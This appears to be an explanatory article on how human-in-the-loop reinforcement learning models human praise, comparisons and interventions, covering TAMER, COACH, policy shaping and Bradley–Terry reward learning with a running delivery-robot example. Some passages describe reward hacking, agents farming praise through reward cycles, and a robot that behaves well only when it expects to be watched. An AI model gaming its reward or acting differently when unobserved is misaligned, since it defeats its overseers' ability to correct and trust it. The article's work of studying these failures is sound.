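# Models of human preferences and interruptions in human-in-the-loop reinforcement learning

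## What a human model is and why a learning agent needs one

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a task by trying things out and receiving a numerical score for the results. In human-in-the-loop reinforcement learning, a person supervises the program while it learns. They may praise or criticise it, pick the better of two attempts, press a stop button or take over the controls. To learn from these responses, the program needs an assumption about how people respond, such as how someone who cares about safety would react to a behaviour compared with someone in a hurry. A human model is a precise version of this assumption. It gives the probability of each human response, given the person's goals and the program's behaviour.

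### Reinforcement learning in brief

The agent is the learning program. At each step it is in some state (everything about its situation that is relevant to what to do next) and takes an action. The action brings it to a new state and earns a reward, a number measuring how good that step was. The agent's policy is a rule that assigns a probability to each available action in every state. A trajectory is a sequence of states and actions, and its return is the sum of its rewards, usually with later rewards weighted slightly less. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected return.

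A delivery robot might reach a fork in a path, where a short route runs along a ledge and a longer route goes around it. The robot earns 10 points for delivering the parcel. It loses 1 point for the time the short route takes, or 2 for the long route. The risk of falling off the ledge takes another 3 points, on average, from the short route. The short route is therefore worth 6 points and the long route is worth 8.

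These two numbers are Q-values. Q(s, a) is the return the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on. V(s) is the return it can expect from state s before it chooses an action, which is the average of the Q-values weighted by how often the policy picks each action. At the fork, V is 7 for a robot that tosses a coin and 8 for one that always goes round. The advantage of an action is Q minus V. *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2021) describes it as the gain from that action over the average action in that state. Going round therefore has an advantage of +1 for the coin-tossing robot and 0 for the robot that always goes round. This dependence on the current policy matters when people give praise, since a person may well praise an agent for doing better than it usually does.

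### Why a person is in the loop

One reason is that rewards are hard to write down. The field's standard illustrations come from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), in which an imaginary cleaning robot might knock over a vase because it can clean faster that way, or find an easy way to maximise the written objective that defeats its purpose (reward hacking). Real agents have done similar things. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) mentions agents that pile up intermediate rewards and never reach the goal, and agents that quit a game early to escape negative rewards. The delivery robot can go wrong without finding a trick. If its designer includes the parcel and the time in the reward but forgets about falls, the ledge route scores 9 and the way round scores 8, so even a perfectly competent learner takes the ledge.

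A person who cannot write the right reward or steer the robot well may still recognise a bad route. Zhang and colleagues compare such a person to a sports coach, who gives useful feedback to athletes whose performance the coach cannot match. Retzlaff, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, expect human input to help most where the reward is difficult or impossible to define. They also argue that all reinforcement learning has people in the loop, since somebody has to choose the reward, the states and the actions.

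The other reason is that exploration does damage. An agent that starts without prior knowledge has to try a bad action, or one much like it, before it can learn that the action is bad. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) measured this damage in three Atari games. As stand-ins for real harm, they labelled certain outcomes catastrophic, such as losing a life on the first level of Road Runner. Agents without oversight caused more than ten thousand catastrophes in each game. In the supervised runs, a person watched every frame for the first four and a half hours and blocked catastrophic moves, and then a classifier trained on that person's decisions took over. The supervised agents caused no catastrophes in Pong or Space Invaders, and in Road Runner the death rate fell from 0.005 per frame to 0.0001.

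With heavy penalties but no human to block their actions, agents still caused catastrophes at a low rate. In Pong, they kept forgetting how bad the outcome was and had to cause it again to relearn. But the result comes from a favourable setting, in which two of the paper's authors were the overseers and chose catastrophes that a last-moment move could avert. They estimated that other Atari games would have taken years of human time. To reduce that labour, *UniIntervene++* (2026) uses a second learning agent to make the routine decisions about when to step in and with what correction, and keeps the human supervisor as a safety backstop.

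### Four kinds of response

Evaluative feedback is praise or criticism of the agent's behaviour, given while it acts. For example, the delivery robot's supervisor says "good" as the robot turns away from the ledge. In a comparison, a person chooses the better of two pieces of behaviour. The supervisor might watch a recording of each route and pick the long one. A set of such choices is called preference data.

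The supervisor can also interrupt the robot, and any interruption counts as an intervention. In a stop, the supervisor presses a button and the robot halts short of the ledge, but it gets no indication of what it should have done. In a takeover, the supervisor steers it around the ledge with a joystick, and the robot records the corrective actions.

Each response leaves much about the person's preferences uncertain. A comparison ranks two trajectories but, as Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026) point out in *MAVRL*, doesn't settle the trade-offs beyond that pair. A stop marks behaviour as unacceptable without showing what would have been best. Kaufmann and colleagues think stops are too infrequent and carry too little information to teach a reward on their own, and class them as a supplement to other feedback. A takeover provides actions as well as a verdict, but it requires a supervisor who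 can do the task, at least for a while.

### From a response to evidence about the reward

In symbols, a human model is a likelihood:

$$P(\text{response} \mid \text{reward}, \text{behaviour})$$

This runs from what the person wants to what the person does. The agent has the opposite problem, because it sees the response and has to work out the want. Bayes' rule turns the one into the other:

$$P(\text{reward} \mid \text{response}, \text{behaviour}) \propto P(\text{response} \mid \text{reward}, \text{behaviour}) \times P(\text{reward})$$

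The agent multiplies how plausible each candidate reward was beforehand by how probable that reward made the response, then rescales the results so that they sum to one.

Suppose the delivery robot considers two candidates equally plausible. In the first, falls matter, and the ledge route is worth 6 and the long route 8. In the second, falls don't matter, and the ledge route is worth 9 and the long route 8. The supervisor picks the long route. The human model gives this pick a probability of 0.88 if falls matter and 0.27 if they don't, since people sometimes make mistakes or click the wrong button. The probability that falls matter then rises from 0.5 to 0.77. If the supervisor picks the long route again, it rises to 0.91.

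The second pick counts in full only because the calculation treats the two responses as independent once the reward is fixed. Baur and colleagues rely on the same assumption when they multiply likelihoods across different kinds of feedback. The assumption is convenient, but it would fail for a bored supervisor who clicks the same side of the screen every time. Summing over every possible reward is also infeasible in a large problem, so many systems use approximations or find the single reward that makes the recorded responses most probable. Most of them use the single-reward method to fit a reward to comparisons.

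How the robot's belief changes depends on the likelihood. If the robot assumed that its supervisor picks at random, the pick would have a probability of 0.5 under both candidates, and the robot's belief would not change. A paper in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) criticizes the usual assumption that people report the truth plus some random noise. It instead models a person who has limited computation and their own aims for what the system comes to believe.

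### Boltzmann choice

The most common likelihood is Boltzmann choice, in which the probability of an option rises exponentially with its value. For an option c from a set C, with value v(c),

$$P(c) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, v(c))}{\sum_{c' \in C} \exp(\beta\, v(c'))}$$

The rationality parameter β sets how reliably the person picks the better option. If the short route is worth 6 and the long one 8, the person picks the long one with probability 0.5 at β = 0 (random choice), 0.73 at β = 0.5, 0.88 at β = 1 and 0.98 at β = 2. The figures 0.88 and 0.27 above come from this formula with β = 1.

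The choice probabilities depend only on the difference in value between the routes, so adding 100 to both leaves them unchanged. Because β multiplies the values, a person with β = 1 and routes worth 6 and 8 chooses each route with the same probability as a person with β = 0.1 and routes worth 60 and 80. β therefore means little unless the scale of the rewards is known.

The Boltzmann formula can be derived from two different assumptions about how people choose. Kaufmann and colleagues assume noisy perception, in which the person sees the value of each option with a random error added and picks whichever looks best. If the errors follow a particular bell-like curve (the Gumbel distribution), Boltzmann choice follows exactly. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, instead assume a person who settles for options that fall short of the best by a fixed amount on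 average. Among all the choice rules that fit this description, Boltzmann choice is the most random, so it builds in the fewest further assumptions. The larger the shortfall, the smaller β. These derivations are reasons to find the formula natural, but they aren't evidence that people choose this way, and measured choices depart from it.

Jeon and colleagues also extended the formula to responses that don't look like choices. They identify the options the person had and the robot behaviour each one amounts to. For a stop, the person could either press the button, which amounts to a trajectory on which the robot stands still from that moment on, or leave it alone, which amounts to the trajectory the robot was about to complete. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) uses the same construction.

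In the delivery robot example, what the robot infers from a stop depends heavily on which options it assumes the supervisor had. Say that standing still is worth 0 and β = 1. A supervisor who thinks the ledge route is worth 6 would then press the button about once in 400 approaches, and one who thinks it is worth 9 about once in 8,000, so a press favours "falls matter" by 20 to 1. Now suppose that the supervisor stops the robot to send it the long way round, which makes pressing the button worth 8. The probabilities of a press become 0.88 and 0.27, and the same press favours "falls matter" by only about 3 to 1. The robot cannot see which options the supervisor had in mind. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that the designer may get an unobserved set of options wrong, and that the inferred reward may suffer.

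### Simulated people and planning around real ones

Researchers use human models to infer what a person wants, and also to stand in for people in experiments. Testing an algorithm may take thousands of responses, which are slow and expensive to collect from real supervisors. A simulated supervisor can provide them quickly and at almost no cost.

An algorithm developed with simulated feedback may come to suit the simulation rather than people. In *Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery* (2026), human and simulated labels disagreed 30% of the time, even though the people giving the labels were authors who knew the task. This was partly because the simulator rejected any trajectory that ended just outside a target region, while a person would often call it close enough. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) found a similar mismatch in ratings,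 with people often giving different ratings to trajectories that the environment scored about equally. The rating method in that study still worked with real participants, so a mismatch does not always make a method fail. Simulated interventions may also differ from real ones. In *Q-OIL* (2026), Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues recorded eight people supervising a simulated robot arm and found that common models were wrong about when people step in.

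An agent can also use a human model for planning, by predicting interventions and taking them into account before it acts. Suppose the delivery robot has the faulty reward on which the ledge is worth 9, and expects its supervisor to stop it there half the time, with no delivery and a return of 0. The ledge route is then worth 4.5, so the robot goes round. It behaves well, but its reward is still wrong, and it will take the ledge on a day when it expects nobody to be watching. The robot has used its model to predict the supervisor but not to learn from them, although the same model can serve for both.

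### When the person steps in, and what they do then

Evaluative feedback and comparisons need one likelihood each. A takeover needs two, because the supervisor decides whether to step in and then decides how to act. Teegavarapu and colleagues write these as a gate g, which gives the probability that the person intervenes, and a corrective policy π_h, which gives the probability of each action once they have control. With π for the robot's own policy, s for the current state and h for the recent history, the probability that action a is carried out is

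$$g(h)\,\pi_h(a \mid h) + (1 - g(h))\,\pi(a \mid s)$$

If the robot on its own picks the way round 40% of the time, and the supervisor intervenes half the time and then steers it round 90% of the time, the robot goes round with probability 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.65. When the person only stops the robot, they supply no corrective actions, so the human model needs only the gate, which gives the probability that they intervene.

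Either of the two halves can be wrong on its own. A supervisor may be excellent at judging when a robot is in trouble but clumsy with the joystick. An algorithm that copies the joystick movements as if an expert had made them will learn the clumsiness.

Models of the gate also differ in what they assume the person has seen. In the Atari experiments, the overseer saw each proposed move before it took effect. Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025), in *MILE*, consider this unrealistic for robots, which can't practically submit every movement for approval. In their model, the person has a mental model of what the robot will do next. They weigh the expected outcome against what they would do themselves and the effort of stepping in. Someone who sees a robot arm swing towards a glass jar at the edge of a counter is likely to grab the controls. They may not intervene if the jar is plastic, even though they expect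 the same movement.

On this view, doing nothing is also a response, with probability 1 − g. When the supervisor leaves the controls alone, Korkmaz and Bıyık's robot treats that as a sign that its actions were good enough. This inference is only as reliable as the gate, because a supervisor who wrongly expected the robot to turn away from the ledge would also have left the controls alone.

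## How praise and criticism during learning are modelled

When a delivery robot turns away from a ledge and its supervisor says "good", the robot receives a number, say +1, which it has to interpret. The supervisor might be grading the turn on a fixed scale or saying that the robot did better than usual, and might also have misjudged the turn. Silence might mean that the supervisor is content or has stopped watching. Each possibility leads to a different model of the human, and under each model the same "good" changes the robot's behaviour differently.

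### Predicting the signal

The simplest approach is to learn what signal the supervisor would give to each action, then take the action with the highest prediction. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, called this TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement). Write f for the supervisor's signal and φ(s, a) for a list of numbers describing the state and action. The predicted signal Ĥ(s, a) is a weighted sum of those numbers, with weights θ. After each signal the agent corrects the weights in proportion to its error, at a learning rate α:

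$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,\big(f - \hat H(s,a)\big)\,\varphi(s,a)$$

If the robot predicted 0 for the turn and receives +1, it will predict more praise for that turn and similar ones. If it receives no feedback, it doesn't change its predictions, because the trainer may be distracted or absent.

A TAMER agent considers only the trainer's next signal, whereas a reinforcement learner normally adds up all expected future reward. Knox and Stone justify this by arguing that an attentive trainer has already considered an action's consequences. If a trainer praises an agent for turning away from a ledge, for example, the praise already reflects the avoided fall, so the agent does not need to account for it again. On this reading, the signal is more like a Q-value than a reward, and Kaufmann and colleagues describe TAMER's feedback as samples of the optimal Q-value.

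Knox and Stone had nine people train TAMER agents to play Tetris, using two keys for praise and criticism. By the third game the agents cleared about 66 lines on average. The closest competing method that learned a value function cleared 5 lines at that point and peaked at 50 after 120 games. Other methods eventually cleared hundreds of thousands of lines, but they learned nothing in their first 500 games. TAMER's advantage was learning fast. Most trainers stopped by the fifth game because they didn't think they could improve the agent further.

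A weighted sum of hand-picked features cannot handle raw video. In *Deep TAMER*, Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017) replaced it with a neural network, part of which they trained beforehand to compress game images. They also stored every signal and reused it many times, because people give feedback too rarely to supply all the examples a network needs. Nine people each trained an agent to play Atari Bowling for 15 minutes. Six of the agents beat their trainer's own score, and the other three matched it. The original TAMER, tested with five trainers, learned nothing useful from the same images. The result covers only one game, but it shows that people can train an agent to play better than they do.

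### Which action the praise was for

In Tetris an agent places less than one piece per second, so it's obvious which placement a key press refers to. A robot that acts thirty times a second will have taken several more actions before its supervisor reacts. Knox and Stone therefore spread the credit for each signal over recent actions, using an assumed distribution of reaction times. Each action's share is the probability that the supervisor was reacting to a moment during that action. They gave no credit to actions less than 0.2 seconds old, since people cannot respond that fast.

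Suppose each of the robot's actions lasts 0.3 seconds and the supervisor's delay is equally likely to be anything from 0.2 to 0.8 seconds. The latest action gets 17% of the credit, the one before it 50% and the one before that 33%. TAMER blends the three actions in these proportions and corrects its prediction for the blend.

Deep TAMER instead corrects the prediction for each action separately, weighting each correction by that action's share. Its window runs from 0.2 to 4 seconds before the signal. At about 20 frames a second, one key press labels some 76 frames, many of which the trainer can't have had in mind. The agent relies on many overlapping presses to separate the frames that deserved praise from those that were just nearby.

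Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2018), in *DQN-TAMER*, simulated a supervisor who gave late and patchy feedback in a maze and a taxi game. Existing algorithms that treated this feedback as immediate could learn worse than with no feedback. The agent's model of the delay didn't have to be exact. Feedback arrived zero, one or two steps late with probabilities of 30%, 60% and 10%, and the agent learned well while assuming all three delays were equally likely.

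Their agent also learned from the game's own score. It kept two predictors, Q̂ for the future score and Ĥ for the human signal, and chose the action with the highest weighted sum:

$$a = \arg\max_{a}\;\big[\,w_Q\,\hat Q(s,a) + w_H\,\hat H(s,a)\,\big]$$

The human weight w_H shrinks towards zero over time, so the supervisor guides early exploration and the score determines the final behaviour. This is attractive if somebody can write down a trustworthy score, but such a score is often unavailable.

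### Praise relative to what the agent usually does

TAMER learns a fixed grade for each action in each state. Knox and Stone suspected that these grades change because trainers expect more as the agent improves. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) tested this by having online participants train a virtual dog to reach a goal by the shortest path that avoided some green squares. The experimenters told each participant that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task, and for two rounds it behaved accordingly. In the third round, every dog took the same safe but roundabout path, and participants rated its first step on a scale from −50 to 50.

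People who had watched a dog perform badly gave the step an average score of +9.8, while those who had watched a dog perform well gave the same step −10.8. Whether the same action in the same state drew praise or criticism therefore depended on what the dog had done before. MacGlashan and colleagues concluded that feedback resembles the advantage, which is how much better an action is than the agent's usual behaviour.

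The third group fits that account less well. An alright dog that takes its usual path is doing no better or worse than before, so its advantage is zero, yet participants gave it −18.3. They may have been annoyed that two rounds of criticism had changed nothing. The experiment is good evidence that feedback depends on the current policy, but weaker evidence that the advantage correctly describes how.

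COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans) puts the advantage reading to work. The agent raises the probability of actions that earn praise and lowers the probability of those that earn criticism:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\, f\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

Here θ stands for the parameters of the policy itself. The gradient ∇ points in the direction that makes the chosen action more likely, and f sets the size of the step and whether it follows or reverses that direction. If f equals the advantage, this is a standard policy-gradient step, which on average improves the expected return until the policy reaches a local optimum.

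With the ledge worth 6 and the way round worth 8, the coin-tossing robot at the fork averages 7, and going round deserves +1. Once the robot goes round 90% of the time, its average rises to 7.8 and going round deserves only +0.2, so the supervisor can praise it less as it learns. A third route worth 7 would deserve +1 while the robot still prefers the ledge, and −1 once it has learned to go round. Animal trainers work in much the same way, rewarding rough approximations first and withdrawing the reward later.

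TAMER can abandon a correct behaviour when the trainer praises it less than before. MacGlashan and colleagues demonstrated this on a small wheeled robot. They used many rapid rewards to train it to stay put when it saw a ball, then trained it to drive forward when it saw a cylinder. When they showed it both objects, it stayed, as they wanted, but after they gave it a single reward for staying, it drove forward. One reward was less than the robot had predicted, so TAMER lowered its estimate for staying below its estimate for driving. Under COACH, by contrast, any praise for staying makes staying more likely.

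The same robot learned all five test behaviours with COACH, each in under two minutes. With TAMER, it learned three and failed on the two that required building on earlier lessons. The only trainer was one of the paper's authors, who deliberately used the strategies COACH was built for, so we can't tell from this comparison how the two would perform with ordinary users.

COACH handles delay by assuming a fixed lag of d steps. It also keeps a running sum of past gradients, called an eligibility trace, and applies the praise to the whole sum. The trace shrinks by a factor λ at each step. With a decision every 33 milliseconds and λ = 0.95, an action one second older counts about a fifth as much. For a special +4 reward the trainer used λ = 0.9999, so earlier actions in a long sequence counted almost as much as recent ones. The lag has to be set for each task. MacGlashan and colleagues used six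 steps, or 0.2 seconds, while *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019), which extended COACH to neural networks, used one step of just over a second.

Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) corrected the convergence claim in COACH's name in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*. They found that the original algorithm weights feedback at the tenth step as heavily as feedback at the first, although the objective discounts later steps, so it can settle on a policy that is too far-sighted. Their version multiplies each update by γᵗ, where γ is the discount factor and t is the number of steps so far. They proved that it converges for three kinds of trainer, who report the immediate reward, the advantage, or only whether the action was the one they wanted. The proofs assume that the trainer is perfectly consistent, and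 the policy may still end at a local optimum.

### Praise as a label that may be wrong

COACH and TAMER both depend on the size of the signal. In 2013 Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, in *Policy Shaping*, proposed treating feedback as evidence about which action is right. Each "right" or "wrong" is a label, and the trainer gives the correct label with probability C. Let Δ be the number of "right" labels for an action minus the number of "wrong" ones. If the action was as likely as not to be right beforehand, and the labels are independent, Bayes' rule gives

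$$P(\text{right}) = \frac{C^{\Delta}}{C^{\Delta} + (1-C)^{\Delta}}$$

For C = 0.8 and two more "right" labels than "wrong" ones, the result is 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04), or about 0.94. Only the difference between the two counts matters, because each "wrong" cancels one "right". A trainer with C = 0.5 is guessing, so the result stays at 0.5 however many labels they give.

The agent then multiplies this probability by the one its own policy gives the action, and rescales the products so that they sum to 1, as Zhang and colleagues describe. Suppose that, from its own experience, the delivery robot would take the ledge 60% of the time and go round 40% of the time. Given the supervisor's labels, the probability that going round is right is 0.94. The ledge has no labels, so its probability stays at 0.5. The products are 0.376 for going round and 0.30 for the ledge, so after rescaling the robot goes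 round 56% of the time.

Δ ranks the actions, so an anonymous NeurIPS reviewer of the paper had some grounds to object that counting labels still treats them as values. But the count measures how sure the agent should be that an action is right, and a small extra "right" can only increase it, so the unlearning seen in TAMER cannot happen here.

The independence assumption is a more serious weakness. With C = 0.8 and five "right" labels in a row, the formula gives a probability of 0.999 that the action is right. If the supervisor has misunderstood the map and thinks the ledge is safe, all five labels repeat one mistake, and the robot assigns that probability to a wrong action. The original method also needs separate labels for each state and action. Wei, Kessler Faulkner and Thomaz, in *Policy Shaping in Continuous State Spaces*, train a neural network to apply labels to similar states, and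 treat the truth of each label as a hidden variable. In simulation, their method matched or beat the alternatives on average, though simulated trainers are unlikely to make systematic mistakes unless programmed to.

### What silence means

TAMER and COACH both leave the agent unchanged when the trainer is silent. This discards information if the trainer has a habit, such as giving feedback only when something goes wrong. According to Zhang and colleagues, Loftin and colleagues (2016) found that some trainers mostly reward correct actions and ignore errors, while others mostly punish errors or hardly respond at all. Loftin and colleagues' model, which MacGlashan and colleagues describe under the name SABL, has parameters for how often the trainer stays silent, which it can learn during training.

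Suppose a supervisor says nothing after 70% of correct actions and 20% of errors. If an action is as likely as not to be correct, then after a silence

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{silence}) = \frac{0.7 \times 0.5}{0.7 \times 0.5 + 0.2 \times 0.5} = 0.78$$

A second silence for the same action would raise the probability that it was correct to 0.92. For a trainer with the opposite habit, who stays silent after 20% of correct actions and 70% of errors, the first silence lowers the probability to 0.22. An agent that mistakes one kind of trainer for the other will update in the wrong direction after every silence. If the two rates are equal, silence carries no information and the agent should ignore it.

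Trainers' feedback habits also depend on their instructions. Zhang and colleagues describe an experiment by Cederborg and colleagues (2015), who changed what trainers meant by silence by telling them how the agent would interpret it. The agent had to interpret silence in the same way to perform well. Habits may also change within a session. Several studies observed that trainers give less feedback as training goes on, and MacGlashan and colleagues say this could be because the trainer is satisfied or because the trainer is tired. A model with fixed feedback rates can't distinguish these cases, and would count a tired trainer's silence as approval. The same ambiguity arises when a supervisor could take over but doesn't.

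### Why an agent should not add up predicted praise

People don't seem to use praise as ordinary reward. Trainers who did would be handing out reward for the learner to accumulate, whereas those who use praise as communication expect the learner to work out what they want. Shah and colleagues cite Ho and colleagues (2019) for behavioural evidence that trainers don't typically report the immediate reward of each step, and the virtual-dog experiment suggests the same. Even so, some early systems, including a controller for a prosthetic arm, successfully treated praise as ordinary reward, which let them use existing algorithms to maximise it.

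An agent that accumulates praise can fall into a positive reward cycle. Suppose the supervisor gives the delivery robot +0.5 for every step that keeps clear of the ledge, and the robot discounts later praise by 0.99 per step. A delivery in ten steps earns

$$0.5 \times \frac{1 - 0.99^{10}}{1 - 0.99} \approx 4.8$$

and then the praise stops, because the task is over. Circling the yard forever earns 0.5 / 0.01 = 50. The supervisor never wanted circling and only meant that each step was fine. They would presumably object once they noticed, but an agent that plans on predicted praise may start circling after they have left.

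Subtracting a constant from the praise can stop the robot from circling but give it a reason to end the run early. At −0.1 a step, circling earns −10 and delivering earns about −1, so the robot prefers to deliver. But falling off the ledge at the second step would earn −0.2, which is better still, if the fall ends the run and nobody has yet criticised it.

In TAMER, the robot compares only the praise it expects for its next action, so it has no reason to circle just to collect more praise later. The trainer therefore has to judge each action with its consequences in mind. Knox and Stone acknowledged that this may not work when an action's results come late or the trainer can't see them.

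They later studied agents that do plan ahead on predicted praise. According to MacGlashan and colleagues, this requires a model of the environment and special treatment of the end of the task. For example, the robot could start a new delivery whenever it finishes one. Ten-step deliveries at +0.5 a step would then also earn 50, so a little extra praise at the door would make delivering the better choice.

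Reading feedback as an advantage removes the incentive in another way. The advantage averages zero over the agent's usual behaviour, so a longer run brings no extra praise in expectation. Shah and colleagues use this fact in their convergence proof, but it holds for a real supervisor only if they stop praising behaviour that has become a habit. If the supervisor keeps saying "good" at the same rate, the corrected COACH maximises the sum of the praise, and the robot goes back to cycling. Shah and colleagues' proof for trainers who give 1 for the wanted action and 0 otherwise has a similar gap, because it adds up praise over an endless run. In a task that ends after ten correct steps, a robot that alternates one step forward with one step back would collect about 50, against 9.6 for finishing.

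More recent work often avoids live praise and asks people to rate recorded clips. Muslimani and Taylor (2024), in *Leveraging Sub-Optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, fit a reward whose sum over a clip matches the person's rating y:

$$\text{minimise}\quad \Big(y - \sum_t \hat r(s_t, a_t)\Big)^2$$

The agent then plans ahead using the learned reward. The reward model first learns to give the lowest possible reward to 50,000 steps of random behaviour, which saves the rater's time. Rating clips also removes the problem of delay, since the person knows which behaviour they are rating. Planning ahead is justified here if a rating measures the total reward in the clip. The simulated raters used in most of the experiments meet this condition because they calculate ratings from the true reward. It is less certain that people meet it, since their ratings don't always follow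 the environment's score.

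## How people's comparisons are modelled

A person comparing two clips of a robot only has to say which is better, without keeping a rating scale consistent over time. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) found it much easier to get consistent comparisons from people than consistent scores, especially for simulated robots. Most later systems kept their human model, in which a person adds up the reward in each clip and usually picks the clip with the larger sum. The evidence suggests that people often don't judge clips this way.

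### The Bradley–Terry model

When there are only two options, A and B, Boltzmann choice gives

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{\exp(\beta\, v(A))}{\exp(\beta\, v(A)) + \exp(\beta\, v(B))}$$

where A ≻ B means that the person prefers A. Dividing the top and bottom by exp(β v(A)) leaves

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\!\big(-\beta\,[v(A) - v(B)]\big)}$$

This is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. With the delivery robot's two routes worth 8 and 6, the supervisor picks the long route with probability 1/(1 + e⁻²) = 0.88 at β = 1 and 1/(1 + e⁻¹) = 0.73 at β = 0.5, as before.

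Christiano and colleagues liken the model to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the gap between two ratings predicts how often the stronger player wins. Here each comparison between two clips corresponds to a game, the person's judgement decides the result, and the fitted values are the clips' ratings.

### Fitting a reward and training on it

Ratings for clips that somebody has already compared are of little use to a robot, which needs a reward for whatever it does next. Christiano and colleagues therefore train a neural network r̂ that takes one observation and one action and outputs a predicted reward. A clip's value is the sum of these predictions over its steps. With β fixed at 1,

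$$\hat P(A \succ B) = \frac{\exp \sum_{t \in A} \hat r(o_t, a_t)}{\exp \sum_{t \in A} \hat r(o_t, a_t) + \exp \sum_{t \in B} \hat r(o_t, a_t)}$$

Three processes run at the same time. In the first, the agent acts, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts its policy to earn more predicted reward. In the second, the system cuts clips of one to two seconds from the agent's recent behaviour and shows them in pairs to a person, favouring pairs on which several copies of the network disagree. The person picks a clip, calls the two equal or says that they can't compare them. In the third, the network learns to predict the answers by minimising the cross-entropy loss:

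$$\text{loss} = -\sum \big[\mu \log \hat P(A \succ B) + (1-\mu)\log \hat P(B \succ A)\big]$$

Here μ is 1 if the person picked A, 0 if they picked B and 0.5 if they called the clips equal. Pairs they couldn't compare are excluded.

Suppose the supervisor prefers the long route. A network that values the routes at 8 and 6 gives this answer a probability of 0.88, so its loss is −ln 0.88 = 0.13. A network that ignores falls and values the routes at 8 and 9 gives the answer a probability of 0.27, so its loss is 1.31. Training then raises the predicted reward of every step in the chosen clip and lowers that of every step in the other. The strength of this adjustment is 1 minus the probability of the answer, or 0.12 for the first network and 0.73 for the second. Because the supervisor doesn't say which step mattered, the network has to learn this from many comparisons in which good and bad steps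 occur in different combinations.

Under this loss, a single accidental click can distort many of the network's predictions. If the total predicted rewards of two clips differ by 10 and the person clicks the wrong clip, the loss is about 10, and training will change many other predictions for the worse to reduce it. Christiano and colleagues therefore assume that people answer at random 10% of the time, which keeps the probability of any answer at or above 0.05 and the loss from a single slip below 3. But *B-Pref* (2021) points out that the inferred preferences can still be wrong if the model leaves out a rater's systematic errors.

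On eight simulated robot tasks, about 700 comparisons were enough to make agents perform close to ones trained on the true reward. The seven Atari games took 5,500 human comparisons each, with mixed results. In Qbert the agent never got past the first level. In the racing game Enduro it beat a standard agent trained on the game's score, because people rewarded any progress towards overtaking a car. Contractors saw less than 1% of what the agent did, and typically took three to five seconds per comparison, or between half an hour and five hours per task. The researchers also used 900 of their own comparisons, made in under an hour, to teach a simulated hopping robot to do backflips, a task for which nobody had written a reward. However, the human results are from single runs, and one of the researchers supplied the comparisons for two of the eight robot tasks.

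People have to keep making comparisons while the agent learns. When Christiano and colleagues gathered all the (simulated) comparisons at the start, the reward network captured only part of the reward. One Pong agent learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, so it repeated the same rally endlessly.

### What comparisons cannot reveal

Suppose the network has learned to give the delivery robot a reward of −1 for each step. Adding 2 to every reward changes this to +1. The total reward of every three-step clip then rises by 6, so the difference between any two of these clips stays the same, and so does the probability of each answer. If all clips have the same length, comparisons cannot determine the reward's offset, the constant added to every step, however many are collected.

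The offset does no harm if every run lasts equally long, but it can change what the agent learns when runs vary in length. If a delivery robot's run ends when it reaches the door, an offset of −1 point per step makes it hurry there, whereas an offset of +1 rewards it for never arriving. Christiano and colleagues avoided this problem by removing the conditions that ended a run. For example, a robot that fell received a penalty and the run continued. They could then shift the predicted rewards to average zero without changing what the agent should do.

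Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, kept episode endings and found that fitting summed reward failed catastrophically without a remedy. One remedy is to include clips that reach an ending early and count every step after the ending as zero reward. If one clip ends after one step and the other runs for three, adding an offset of 2 to each real step adds 2 to the first clip and 6 to the second. This changes the difference between their summed rewards, so the comparison carries information about the offset.

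As with any Boltzmann choice, β and the reward's scale also cannot be determined separately from comparisons, so Christiano and colleagues could leave β at 1 and let the network learn the scale. The best policy is the same at any scale, so this ambiguity is usually harmless. It matters when the fit includes another term that depends on the size of the reward.

Even when people make no mistakes, their comparisons can lack information the robot needs. In an example adapted from Knox and colleagues, suppose the delivery robot can take a shortcut that gains w points half the time and loses 10 the other half, or a safe route worth 0. The shortcut is better on average if w is 11 and worse if w is 9. In both cases, a person who compares outcomes without error ranks the win first, the safe route second and the loss last, so the robot can't learn from their answers which route to take.

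If the person errs as Boltzmann choice predicts, the frequency of their errors identifies the better route in principle. At β = 1, they would prefer the safe route to a win about once in 60,000 comparisons if w is 11, and once in 8,000 if w is 9. In practice, nobody will collect that many comparisons of one pair.

### Summed reward or regret

Say the robot is ten steps from the door and loses 1 point per step. In one three-step clip it walks towards the door, and in the other it walks away. The rewards in each clip sum to −3. A person who judges clips by this sum, called the partial return, would be indifferent, so the model predicts a 50/50 split. Most people would surely pick the clip in which the robot approaches the door.

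Knox and colleagues propose that people respond to regret. Let V* and Q* be the values if the agent acts optimally from then on. The regret of a clip is

$$\text{regret} = \sum_t \big[V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t, a_t)\big]$$

If nothing in the environment is random, the intermediate values cancel and this becomes

$$\text{regret} = V^*(\text{start}) - \big[\text{reward in the clip} + V^*(\text{end})\big]$$

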